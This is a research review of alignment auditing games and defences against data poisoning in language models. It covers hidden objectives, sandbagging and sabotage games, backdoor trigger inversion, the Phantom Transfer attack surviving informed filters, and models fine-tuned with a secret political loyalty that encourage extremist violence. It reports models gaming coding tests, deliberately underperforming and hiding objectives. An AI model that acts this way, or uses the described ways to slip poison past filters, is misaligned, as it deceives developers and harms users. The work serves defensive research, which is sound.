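Researchers also test auditors through games in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In an influential 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this. Three of the four human teams discovered the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

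Language models can replay an auditing game without remembering the answer, which people can't do. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that replayed the Marks game. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor.

Other games have kept humans involved. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, challenged a team to find models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's usual checks would expose models that sabotaged the company's work. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three large models. tushard summarised the results from the organisers' update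 in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

| Game | What the auditor knew | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's replay of the Marks game | The model is misaligned in some way | Chat, training data and internal workings | 13% of single agents succeeded, and 42% of combined attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The model has a planted behaviour | Chat, plus one extra tool in most runs, but no training data | 35.5% success with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool |
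| Jane Street's contest | Each model has a hidden trigger | Chat, weights and internal activity | Three entrants solved one model, and nobody fully solved the other two |
| Taylor and colleagues | Some of five models may underperform on purpose | Chat, test results, internal workings and a weaker benign model; later, further training | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Some of five models may be saboteurs | Automated test conversations and reports, with a human reading them | 5 of 5 classified correctly |

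The task was easier in one way in the first three games, because auditors knew there was something to find. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, an auditor could also submit ten guesses and succeed if any one of them was right. Those success rates are not comparable with the true positive rates in Egler and colleagues' study, where a wrong guess about a benign model counted as a false alarm. The last two games did include benign models, but their auditors were told which family of behaviour to look for, so they already count as informed on the ladder.

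### Where hypotheses come from without the data

Access to the training data mattered in the Marks game too. Anthropic found that its agents relied most on a tool for searching the data by meaning and on tools for reading the model's internal workings. But a single agent often pursued an early hypothesis for too long. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do less well on others.

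An auditor without the training data can sometimes get the model to reproduce what it learned. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. An auditor who could only chat with the model rarely discovered this. Sheshadri and colleagues then provided a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. The auditor compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

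In the tea case, the same tool might produce customers who keep mentioning rain. But how easily such tools expose a behaviour depends on how the model learned it. Some of the 56 models had learned from documents that described the behaviour, and others from conversations that demonstrated it, as the Fernhill pairs do. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded with 51.3% of the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and with 22.2% of the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had received stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

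Sheshadri and colleagues also found that checking a good hypothesis was much easier than thinking of one. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A tool that read the model's internal activity pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. In cases like this, even a vague description of the mechanism could have helped the auditor find the problem, because it already had the evidence.

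Clues can also distract the auditor from better ideas. Some auditors received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing tool, had held with the model. They asked the model about a third as many questions as auditors without the summaries, and many of those questions were about themes from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, they identified the model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 of 64 for auditors using chat alone.

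*AuditBench* and similar games rely on behaviours that researchers planted by narrow fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that the results vary with the training method and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The concern about natural behaviours matters less for poisoned data, since an attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose. It matters more that the poison may be a tiny part of a large corpus and may leave a fainter trace than fine-tuning on several thousand demonstrations.

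### Finding the wrong backdoor

The organisers of Jane Street's contest described each model's trigger only as "a specific way of prompting it that causes dramatically different behavior", according to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*. They also supplied the models' full weights, so contestants could compare each model with the one it came from.

This comparison worked well on a small practice model. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the contestant zxsimon explains how he and a friend exaggerated the differences between that model and its original until it began reciting the golden ratio. They then searched for inputs that would produce the same recitation and found phrases about pi. Without any description of the attack, they had come very close to the intended trigger, which was the first 15 digits of pi.

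*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls this kind of backwards search trigger inversion. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but the report describes traditional detection methods as computationally infeasible for today's large language models, partly because there are so many possible text inputs.

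The results for the three main models in the contest supported this. zxsimon found strange inputs that made each model repeat a certain word endlessly. The method could not find similar inputs for the original model, and a word that worked for one altered model did not work for another. These sensible checks suggested that the effects came from the organisers' changes. But the repeated word had nothing to do with the behaviour intended for the first model, which was to work out the next step of the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid, when given a starting board.

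tushard had a similar experience. A harmless line stating that the year was 2025 made the first model write a less secure login program, while the same line with 2026 did not. This looked very much like a backdoor, and it was repeatable, but it wasn't the one that the organisers had planted. An auditor told that the trigger was a board game position would have known to ignore both discoveries.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) adds this difficulty to its test with decoy phrases that are special to the model but are not the trigger. The auditor gets no hint that a backdoor exists and is not allowed to run the model. It compares the model's weights with those of the original and a few clean fine-tuned versions, using a statistic built for this one problem. The method therefore includes some knowledge of the attack, even though the instructions do not.

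### When people read the evidence

False clues caused more trouble in Taylor and colleagues' game, because the opposing team planted them. It gave models odd habits, such as switching languages or using many double negatives, that did not affect their test results. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two that were hiding their abilities, a worse result than random guessing would give on average.

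In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models further. One correct worked example was enough to bring out the full abilities of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The auditors classified only two of the five models correctly. They knew throughout what kind of behaviour to look for, but lacked a sign that distinguished it from harmless oddities.

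Treutlein and colleagues' auditor had an easier task, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. An automated system held about 2,100 test conversations, starting from the same instructions Anthropic would use in a normal check. A human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models.

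The automated system alone exposed only one of the three. It had correctly flagged sabotage in nearly all the relevant conversations, but this evidence disappeared from the overall report and the average scores because all five models also misbehaved in more ordinary ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging removes flukes, but it can also remove evidence that is rare but true. The combined audit of Egler and colleagues partly avoided this problem because its final auditor could go back to the full records and investigate for itself.

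### Stronger auditors

A more capable model should be better at forming and testing hypotheses. In Egler and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent than two other models at turning patterns in the training data into questions for the fine-tuned model. Using only questions and the data, it caught 20.3% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 16.6% for OpenAI's o3. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so their results don't set a limit on what a generic auditor can do.

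Newer auditors can still benefit from a hint. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors to test whether other models would cheat on impossible coding tasks. The auditors already had a description of the behaviour. Adding records of the tested model's past performance on a related benchmark, with a short summary of that benchmark, raised the average cheating score in all four pairings of auditor and tested model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. The summary alone produced most of the increase.

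The summary probably helped the auditors set up situations that tempted the model to cheat. But the effect vanished when the researchers framed the same behaviour differently. The records also had no consistent effect on how often auditors drew out two other behaviours, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user's bad suggestion. Nobody had planted any of these behaviours, so the scores measure how much misconduct the auditors provoked, not how accurately they could tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

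## Does a full description of the attack let a filter remove the poison?

Draganov and colleagues gave their oracle judge about as much help as a description can provide, and had it delete every sample that looked poisoned. Models fine-tuned on the remaining samples still came to favour the target. Yet the same kind of filter caught all the poison from several other attacks when it was given descriptions of them.

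### How the researchers made the poison

The researchers played the attacker. They started from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and had a model write new answers. In most tests the model was Google's Gemma 3. They asked it for concise answers and gave it a hidden instruction to love one of four targets, which were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. They also made a clean dataset by asking the same model for concise answers with no instruction about a target.

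They then screened the poisoned answers twice. First they deleted any answer that matched one of roughly 100 word patterns for the target. The British list included "Westminster", but also "lovely" and "brilliant". Then they gave GPT-5.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, a description of the attack with examples of how a liking for the target might show. The model rated each remaining answer three times, and they excluded any answer with even one rating above zero.

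Every answer that survived counts as poisoned because it came from a model with the hidden instruction, but many are what any model would write. For example, the model instructed to love the UK answered "59°" when asked to convert 15 °C to Fahrenheit. Since the whole dataset counts as poisoned, a filter's true positive rate is the share of the dataset that it deletes.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on each dataset. After training on data from Gemma 3, the models named the target in 51% of their answers on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The rate ranged from 2% for the open model OLMo 2 on Stalin to 92% for Gemma 3 on Reagan.

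### What each filter had to work with

In the first step, the basic judge, also GPT-5.1-mini, was told that the dataset was meant to teach concise answers and that somebody might have added malicious samples. It looked for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 samples and summarised what the poison seemed to be and how to recognise it. In the second step, it checked each sample separately using only that summary, so if the summary was wrong, it removed the wrong samples.

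For the oracle judge, the researchers skipped the first step and wrote the summary themselves. The version for Catholicism described the attack and warned that the most obvious cases were already gone. It then listed signs to look for, such as popes, rosaries, Latin phrases and an emphasis on tradition. The last item was "Statistical patterns encoding Catholic preference". That may well describe the poison accurately, but a judge reading a single answer can't check for it.

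The two word counters deleted every sample containing a word whose increase in frequency, from the reference dataset to the suspect dataset, passed a threshold. The researchers set the basic counter's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of another clean dataset. The oracle counter's reference dataset was a clean version of the same data, so the poison was the only difference between the two. Neither counter would detect a change that made a thousand ordinary words each 2% more common.

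### Attacks that the filters caught

The filters did well on attacks from earlier work.

| Attack | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An odd word inserted in samples with malicious answers | Basic judge | Caught every poisoned sample |
| Data that leads a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Oracle judge | Caught the poison |
| Data about Israeli dishes | Oracle judge | Caught every poisoned sample, with no false positives |
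| Answers to quiz questions hidden in a code, in two versions | Oracle judge with the codebook | Caught all 1,035 poisoned samples in each version, with no false positives |

A judge told only that something might be wrong could work out what to delete, because the inserted word was nonsense and the answers that came with it were openly harmful.

The next two attacks work by generalisation, meaning that the model draws a broader lesson from the data than any one sample contains. The oracle word counter also stopped the Hitler data but caught none of the poison in the dishes data, where the judge caught all of it. That is a real success for a filter with a description, but Draganov and colleagues give no result for the basic judge on either dataset, so it is unclear whether the judge needed the description. It might not have, because the poison had features, such as dates and answer tags,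 that a generic judge reading 1,000 samples could conceivably have noticed. The researchers used rules based on such features to remove the poison when they made clean reference data for the word counter.

The codes came from a paper by Davies and colleagues about the limits of filters that examine one sample at a time. In one code, a quiz question appears inside a forum discussion that ends with a request to name a random flower. The model names one of four flowers, each of which stands for a possible answer to the quiz question. In the other code, four wordings of the same verdict stand for the answers. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt both codes with harmless general-knowledge questions and gave the judge the complete codebook.

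The perfect score is less impressive because the clean samples used for comparison looked nothing like the poison. They asked the same quiz questions openly and gave the letter of the right answer, and the judge had instructions not to flag samples of that kind. A fairer test would have included forum discussions where someone really wanted to know the name of a flower. The judge was also GPT-5, a larger model than the one that failed on Phantom Transfer, and there was again no generic judge for comparison.

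### What the filters did to Phantom Transfer

On the four Phantom Transfer datasets, the basic judge flagged 0.3%, 0.1%, 1.1% and 1.2% of the samples. The oracle judge flagged 1.4%, 2.3%, 2.8% and 5.8%.

The deleted samples suggest what each filter responded to. The word counters flagged the formatting of computer code. The basic judge looked for misconduct, and in the Catholic dataset it removed random passwords, a request for the first digits of a credit card number and a headline about the death of Will Smith. The oracle judge did find traces of the targets. It flagged the pro-UK model's answer of "Tea. Rain." to a request for two liquids. It also flagged the model's use of y = mx + c as an equation relating two variables, where an American textbook would usually have y = mx + b.

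Some of its other choices look like accidents. It flagged a summary describing cats as "independent, graceful, and affectionate", probably because "grace" was on its list of Catholic signs. The passage being summarised already included the phrase "a unique grace" about cats, so a model with no religious instruction could easily have written the same summary.

Deleting these samples had little effect on the attack. The table gives the average attack success rate over 16 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of four models and four targets.

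| What happened to the data before training | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Basic word counter | 52% |
| Oracle word counter | 53% |
| Basic judge | 53% |
| Oracle judge | 48% |
| Another model reworded every answer | 36% |
| Clean data instead of poisoned | 0.25% |

Random deletion should not make an attack stronger, so the five-point gap between the top two rows is probably noise. Each model answered only about fifty questions, and the researchers trained one model per combination. The oracle judge's result is three points below the figure for no filter and about six below the basic judge's. The oracle judge beat the basic judge in 10 of the 16 combinations, lost in 5 and tied in 1. The description therefore helped very little, if at all.

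Rewording the answers worked better than either judge, even though it does not require telling poisoned answers from clean ones. But more than a third of the answers still named the target.

The experiment was hard for any filter because all of the data was poisoned, so deleting part of it leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poisoned. The attack gets weaker only if the filter removes the most potent samples, or nearly everything. The same filter could accomplish more in a mixed dataset. For example, if half of 10,000 samples were poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would leave 500 poisoned samples and 4,950 clean ones, cutting the poisoned share from 50% to 9%. That might be enough, because the share matters more than the count for this attack. But a filter that caught only 3% of the poisoned samples, as the oracle judge did on average,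 would barely change the mixture.

### How much of the failure was built in

Before the oracle judge searched the data, the attacker had screened it with a very similar judge. That judge used the same model, a similar account of the attack and nearly the same list of signs, and it read every answer three times. The low detection rates therefore mostly measure how often a second informed judge disagrees with the first. They are weak evidence of how much of the original poison an informed judge can find.

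The screening also makes the comparison between the two judges unfair, because it removed the samples that the description would have helped the oracle judge find. To learn what the description adds, the researchers would have to run both judges on Gemma 3's original, unscreened answers.

The closest experiment to that test is in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the November 2025 forum post in which the group introduced the attack. They trained some models on data filtered only by word patterns and others on data also filtered by the informed judge. Adding the judge weakened the attack. Models trained on the Catholic data named Catholicism much less often when asked about their favourite thing, but many of them now preferred Eastern Orthodoxy. Similarly, models trained on the Stalin data often favoured Lenin, and those trained on the British data sometimes favoured Ireland. The group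 concluded that the extra filtering reduced the attack's precision more than its strength.

Whether that counts as a successful defence depends on what the attacker wants. If a filter left the travel assistant with a general preference for hot drinks, the contractor would have wasted his money, but the travel company would still have a model with a preference it didn't ask for.

Even on the screened data, the oracle judge flagged about four and a half times as many samples as the basic one. This may be due to its instructions rather than greater sensitivity. It was instructed, in capital letters, to flag every sample that could lead to a positive association with the target. In its first step, the basic judge was instructed to treat avoiding false positives as being as important as catching poisoned samples.

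Running the oracle judge on the clean concise answers would settle this. If it flagged 3% of those too, its sensitivity (d′) would be zero. Draganov and colleagues say that the filters flagged clean data about as often as poisoned data, but they give no figure for the oracle judge on this dataset, so its d′ is unknown.

None of this affects the more important result that the data left after an informed screen and an informed filter still changed the models. An attacker can use the same language models as the developer, and can run a likely filter over the poison before handing it over. Phantom Transfer is strong evidence that this can work, but much weaker evidence that a description would fail against an attacker who had not filtered the poison first.

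### Why a codebook helps more than a history

The successful descriptions and the unsuccessful one contained different kinds of information. With a codebook, the judge knows what a poisoned sample looks like. If a forum discussion contains a quiz question and an answer naming a flower, the judge can look up the flower and check whether it stands for the right answer. This would be useful even in the fairer test with real requests for flowers. People who didn't know the code and picked at random among the same four flowers would match the right answer a quarter of the time, so ten matches in a row would happen by chance about once in a million.

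The description of Phantom Transfer mostly explains how the data was made. A judge who reads it learns that the answer "59°" came from a model instructed to love the UK, but a model without those instructions would have given the same answer. Knowing how a sample was made does not help a judge who cannot work out what difference the instructions made to it.

For any answer, the evidence that it is poisoned can be written as

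log [ P(answer | hidden instruction) / P(answer | no hidden instruction) ],

where P is the probability that the source model would write that answer. The value is close to zero for "59°" and presumably positive for "Tea. Rain." To calculate it, an auditor has to run the source model with and without the instruction. The oracle judge knew which model had written the data, but could not run it. A developer could, since Gemma 3's weights are public, and could try a reasonable guess at the instruction's wording. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven treatments of the data, counting random deletion, and this was not among them.

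Such a calculation would probably still make a poor filter, because most answers would give very little evidence either way. Suppose that d′ for a single answer is 0.14, a figure invented for this example. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter would catch only 1.4% of the poison. But an auditor who adds up the evidence from independent answers gains sensitivity in proportion to the square root of their number. For 10,000 answers, d′ would be 14, and the auditor could hardly mistake the poisoned dataset for a clean one. An auditor who didn't know the target in advance could test 10,000 candidate targets and keep the overall false positive rate at 1% by setting the alarm level at about 4.8 standard deviations.

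In that case the auditor could reject the dataset even if it couldn't identify the poisoned samples, which would be enough for a developer deciding whether to accept data from a contractor.

One of the researchers' tests supports the idea that each answer carries a faint signal. They trained a small model on labelled examples to sort answers into five classes, one for clean answers and one for each target. The paper reports an accuracy of roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another, where it also reports a larger training set. Guessing would give 20%. The classifier failed as a filter. After the researchers deleted every answer it did not label clean, GPT-4.1 Mini still picked up the preferences from the remaining 4,266 to 11,965 answers per target. But a classifier that beats chance on single answers could do very well if its results were added up across a whole dataset. It would need samples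 of the poison for training, which a real developer would seldom have before an attack.

### What the poison might be

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a February 2026 follow-up, acknowledged that the nature of the poison was unknown. None of the three explanations tested fitted all the results.

The attack survived after the oracle judge removed revealing samples, such as the talk about forging ahead that filled the pro-Stalin data, so those samples were not its only cause. Rewording every answer weakened the attack but left most of the effect, so the exact choice of words may explain part of the effect.

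The third was that training on many slightly biased answers gives the model a constant internal push towards the target. To test this, the researchers gave the source model no hidden instruction and instead shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with liking the target. The effect on the resulting data was obvious. When asked to turn the word "Hello" upside down, one model wrote about divine light. But models trained on this data mentioned the target or something closely related in fewer than 20% of answers in most tests, and in at most 26% in any test. The researchers note that other ways of producing the push might work better.

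That result is a problem for a filter that relies on a list of telltale signs. Data that any judge would have flagged had a weaker effect than data that had passed every check, so the samples that look most like poison may not be the ones with the most effect.

A participant in the discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models* offered an explanation that fits this pattern. Each training sample nudges the model slightly, and in ordinary data the nudges point in all directions and cancel out. If many of them lean even slightly towards the target, they add up. Training would then combine thousands of signals too faint to detect individually, as the hypothetical auditor in the previous section did. A judge that examines each sample separately can't do this.

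Other participants distinguished this from subliminal learning, the earlier phenomenon on which the attack builds. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data such as lists of numbers, generally only if the two models are closely related. A taste for tweed and cornflower blue, by contrast, is associated with Britain, and every language model has learned that association. Phantom Transfer works between unrelated models, which suggests that it uses shared associations like this one. One commenter thought this made the attack less frightening, since a monitor built on a different model could in principle learn to recognise it.

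Poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor, were more potent than poisoned answers to factual questions. According to the follow-up post, a dataset made half of poisoned open-ended answers and half of clean ones had no effect, but the attack worked when poisoned factual answers replaced the clean half. The researchers took this to mean that even the factual answers carried some poison. A commenter suggested instead that the clean answers had been counteracting the preference. If so, a developer could weaken the attack by adding clean data without identifying any poisoned samples, though the researchers point out that this requires a lot of trusted data.

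The attack's success also seems to depend on the trained model's existing preferences. Draganov and colleagues repeated the attack with 30 public figures and compared the results with how highly each figure ranked in the model's preferences. With the middle-sized version of Gemma 3, the attack raised mentions of Albert Einstein by 56 percentage points and of Nelson Mandela by 50, and both ranked high. It had no effect on mentions of Al Capone, who ranked near the bottom, but it also had none on mentions of Richard Feynman or George Orwell, who ranked well above average. A high ranking apparently helps but is not enough, and it may not be necessary either, since the attack worked for some models with Stalin as the target.

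This makes it doubtful that the method would work for Fernhill. All the targets in these experiments were famous, whereas Fernhill is an obscure brand of tea, so a model has hardly any associations with it for the data to draw on. A commenter on the first post raised the same question about less prominent targets, which many real attackers would care about.

All of these results come from one group of researchers, which has since extended the attack. With 5,000 poisoned answers, they got a small Llama model to claim to be conscious in 56% of its replies to questions on the subject, compared with 16% after clean training. They also made the preference depend on a trigger, so that models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and the oracle judge did not stop that version either. The attack worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target.

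### Guessing the target from the data

The comments on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* also include a small test of an auditor that knew the mechanism but not the target. One reader predicted that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could guess the target from the data more than 20% of the time. Another reader tested this by giving the model the text of the post, with the target blanked out, and 1,000 samples from each of five datasets. The model correctly named the United Kingdom and New York City, which was a target in the early experiments. It answered "Russia" for Stalin and missed Catholicism and Reagan.

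One author replied with results from a more generic test, in which Claude was told only that the dataset was supposed to teach concise answers and might be poisoned. Claude recognised the Stalin data as favouring Russia over the West. It thought the New York data was meant to make models invent facts and the British data was meant to make them worse at design tasks.

If "Russia" counts as correct, the informed auditor got three out of three and the generic one got one out of three. But the author compared them only on the three datasets where the informed auditor had already succeeded, so its perfect score was guaranteed. The generic auditor might have done better on Catholicism or Reagan, where the informed one had failed. The British and Stalin datasets also contained a few fairly obvious samples. Neither auditor was given a clean dataset, so we can't tell how often they would have reported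 poisoning in clean data.

The generic auditor noticed real oddities in the data, such as very short replies to requests for a design, but it explained them with the wrong kind of attack. Knowing that the attacker was trying to make the model like something would have ruled out both of its wrong answers.

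## Which facts help an auditor who questions the trained model?

An auditor has to question the trained model if poison has got past the filters, or if the developer has the finished model but not its training data. A description of the attack can then suggest what to ask and in what situation. Lamerton and Roger measured how much each fact helps by auditing models they had given a secret loyalty.

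*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a position paper by Lamerton, Roger, Draganov and others, defines a model with a secret loyalty as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state or a company executive, without disclosing it. Lamerton and Roger built a narrow version by fine-tuning three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encourage the user, even towards violence. Otherwise they behave like normal assistants.

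About 65% of the 60,000 training conversations showed the loyal behaviour. In the rest, the model refused because the user either was not an extremist or supported somebody else. In the examples that Lamerton and Roger posted online, the target is Emmanuel Macron. One of their models encouraged an extremist who supported Macron and refused to help one who supported Giorgia Meloni.

In new conversations similar to the training data, all three models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time when the trigger was present. They showed it at most 2.5% of the time without the trigger and at most 1% for other politicians. Three more models with 7 billion parameters were trained on a mix of poisoned and ordinary conversations, with 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% poisoned. These models showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of cases.

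### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger questioned every model with five fixed techniques. In interrogation, the auditor asks the model outright whom it serves. In an assistant prefill, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, ending in words such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues. A scratchpad prefill works the same way, but the text is made to look like the model's private notes. In base-model generation, the auditor drops the chat format and gives the model a sentence to finish, such as "The assistant has a secret loyalty to". With model-completed user turns, the auditor writes only the opening message, and the model writes both sides of the conversation from there.

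They wrote ten prompts for each technique at each level of knowledge, and collected three answers to each prompt from each of three models. At the higher levels, the prompts mentioned the trigger, the target or both. The table combines the five techniques and the three models, so each result is out of 450 answers.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What it is looking for | Detections, undiluted poison | Detections, diluted poison |
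|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A hidden objective | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | The target, trigger and behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The above and the trigger | The target and behaviour | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2 and the target | The trigger and behaviour | 21 (4.7%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| 5 | Both the trigger and the target | Confirmation of the loyalty | 52 (11.6%) | 10 (2.2%) |

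At level 4, each technique's detection rate on each undiluted model ranged from 0% to 17%. The highest rate came from interrogating the middle-sized model, where 5 of 30 answers revealed the loyalty. On the diluted models, no technique's detection rate exceeded 1 in 30. The original Qwen models, which had never learned the loyalty, produced no confirmed detections at any level.

These rates are for single answers, but an auditor may need only one revealing answer. Each undiluted model gave five to nine revealing answers at level 4, so the audit could have exposed all three models. It would have exposed none of them at levels 1 to 3.

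A real auditor would find it harder to recognise a revealing answer, however. A language model graded the answers, and people then checked the ones it flagged. Although the grader had the correct answer and instructions warning that models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions, the checkers rejected about a third of its flags. The grading was also strict, because an answer had to match the target, the trigger and the behaviour. Completing "My loyalty is to" with only the right name would have counted as a miss, although an auditor at level 2 would have found that name very useful.

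The detailed results for all the trained models add up to 103 confirmed detections, but in the paper's total, the checkers confirmed 71 of 106 flags. Some of the rates at levels 4 and 5 may be too high as a result. This doesn't affect the zeros at the lower levels.

### Why the trigger was not enough

The auditor fails at level 3, even though it knows about the trigger, because the trigger in this attack includes the target. The user must want to help one particular politician, and the auditor knows only that the user must want to help somebody. If it guesses the wrong politician, the model refuses, as it was trained to do. The auditor could try a list of politicians, but each one would need its own batch of conversations.

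The auditor at level 4 has the politician's name, which was missing, so its questions mention the politician. This supplies part of the trigger even if the auditor does not know what the trigger is.

But the target isn't generally more useful to know than the trigger. In the tea case, rain is a complete trigger, so an auditor told about it could ask what to pack for a wet weekend and see Fernhill in the answer. If the auditor knew only about Fernhill, they could ask many questions about the brand without mentioning the weather, and so never trigger the behavior. A fact helps if it lets the auditor create the situation in which the model misbehaves, and how the attacker designed the trigger determines which fact that is.

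### When the auditor knows everything

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, which can adapt its questions to the model's answers. A researcher gives Petri a short instruction in ordinary language. An auditor model then plans a scenario and plays the user over several turns, inventing documents or tools as needed. It can also go back and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the conversation on qualities such as how concerning it was, so people can read the worst ones first. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs with the third version.

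Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. People who read the conversations found no sign of the loyalty at levels 1 to 3. The judge's scores for the trained models stayed close to those for the original models up to level 4.

When Petri is given a generic instruction, whether it tries the right situation depends on luck. In the auditing game run by Sheshadri and colleagues, summaries of Petri's conversations raised auditors' success at identifying a model that deferred too much to users from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. Across all the hidden behaviours, however, the summaries lowered success from 35.5% to 30.9%, because Petri's standard instructions covered a fairly narrow range of situations.

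At level 5, Petri's instruction was to play angry, disillusioned supporters of the politician who were ready to do something extreme. This drew out the loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 conversations with the smallest model, 10 with the middle one and 8 with the largest. It also drew out the behaviour in 14 of 20 conversations with a fourth model, which had 7 billion parameters and was trained without the examples of refusal.

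But the original version of the smallest model also looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations, or 70%. With so few conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and the rate for the trained version anywhere from 22% to 61%. An auditor who treated this behaviour as proof of loyalty would have been more likely to wrongly flag the original model than to correctly flag the trained one.

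Lamerton and Roger's explanation is that the loyal behaviour consists of helping a user with a request, and small models with weak safeguards often help with requests they should refuse. The full description led Petri to make such requests. The trained models were also trained on thousands of refusals in similar situations, which may have made them more cautious than the original models. In the largest model, the harmful answers were more clearly tied to the politician.

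Even with full knowledge of the attack, Petri rarely succeeded on the diluted models. It elicited the loyal behaviour in 3 of 20 conversations with one model and in none with the other two, although all three showed it in most conversations that resembled their training data. A written description of the trigger was evidently not enough for Petri to reproduce it. Petri might have done better with a few of the poisoned conversations to imitate.

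### Swapping in other politicians

An informed auditor names the suspected target in its own questions, so it needs a way to tell a loyal model from one that is just going along with the conversation. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the middle-sized model four times, each time replacing the target with another politician and changing nothing else. If the model were simply willing to encourage extremists, changing the name would make no difference.

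Three of Petri's four judge scores were clearly higher for the real target than for the alternatives. With the five fixed techniques, 18% of answers revealed a loyalty to the real target, compared with 4% to 8% for each alternative. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the fixed techniques alone would be weak evidence. The control failed at level 4 because Petri drew out the behaviour too rarely even for the real target.

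The result also depends on which politicians the auditor compares with the target. The model that had never seen refusals showed the loyal behaviour for other politicians 19% of the time, but the rate varied widely between them. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled the target, and in none of 11 about a less similar one. An auditor who compared the target only with the similar politician could have missed most of the effect.

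An auditor who swaps politicians still needs to compare the results with those from the original model, which may already have favoured some politicians over others. Similarly, an auditor who asks the travel assistant whether Fernhill would be nice on a wet day should also ask about other teas, and ask the original model the same questions. If only the fine-tuned model prefers Fernhill, the fine-tuning is the likely cause.

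The comparison model should also be as similar as possible in other respects. Treutlein and colleagues found that all five models in their game, including the two benign ones, scored much higher for misalignment than the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor who compared them with the released version would have caught every saboteur but falsely accused both benign models. Treutlein and colleagues therefore regard Petri's absolute scores as meaningless, since the scores depend on how provocative the test conversations are.

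### Reading the data instead

Lamerton and Roger's dataset monitor found the same loyalty with no description. The monitor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the request to rate each sampled conversation did not mention poisoning, loyalty or politics.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned among the top-rated conversations | Plausible range for this share |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 36% to 92% |
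| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 6% to 79% |

The ranges are so wide that the decline could be chance. Precision also doesn't account for the poison that the monitor missed. Random samples of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations at these three dilutions. If they did, the monitor gave its top rating to 9 of about 22 poisoned conversations (roughly 40%) and 6 of about 278 clean ones (2%), which would make its sensitivity (d′) about 1.8.

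A monitor can expose the attack even if it misses more than half of the poison, though it would be a poor filter. If these estimates are right, a sample of 100 conversations from the most diluted dataset has about a 70% chance of including a poisoned one with the top rating, and a sample of 500 almost certainly includes one. A person who read it would see a model giving practical advice on political violence and would struggle to find an innocent explanation. By contrast, an auditor who knew the target but could only question the diluted models got 2 revealing answers out of 450.

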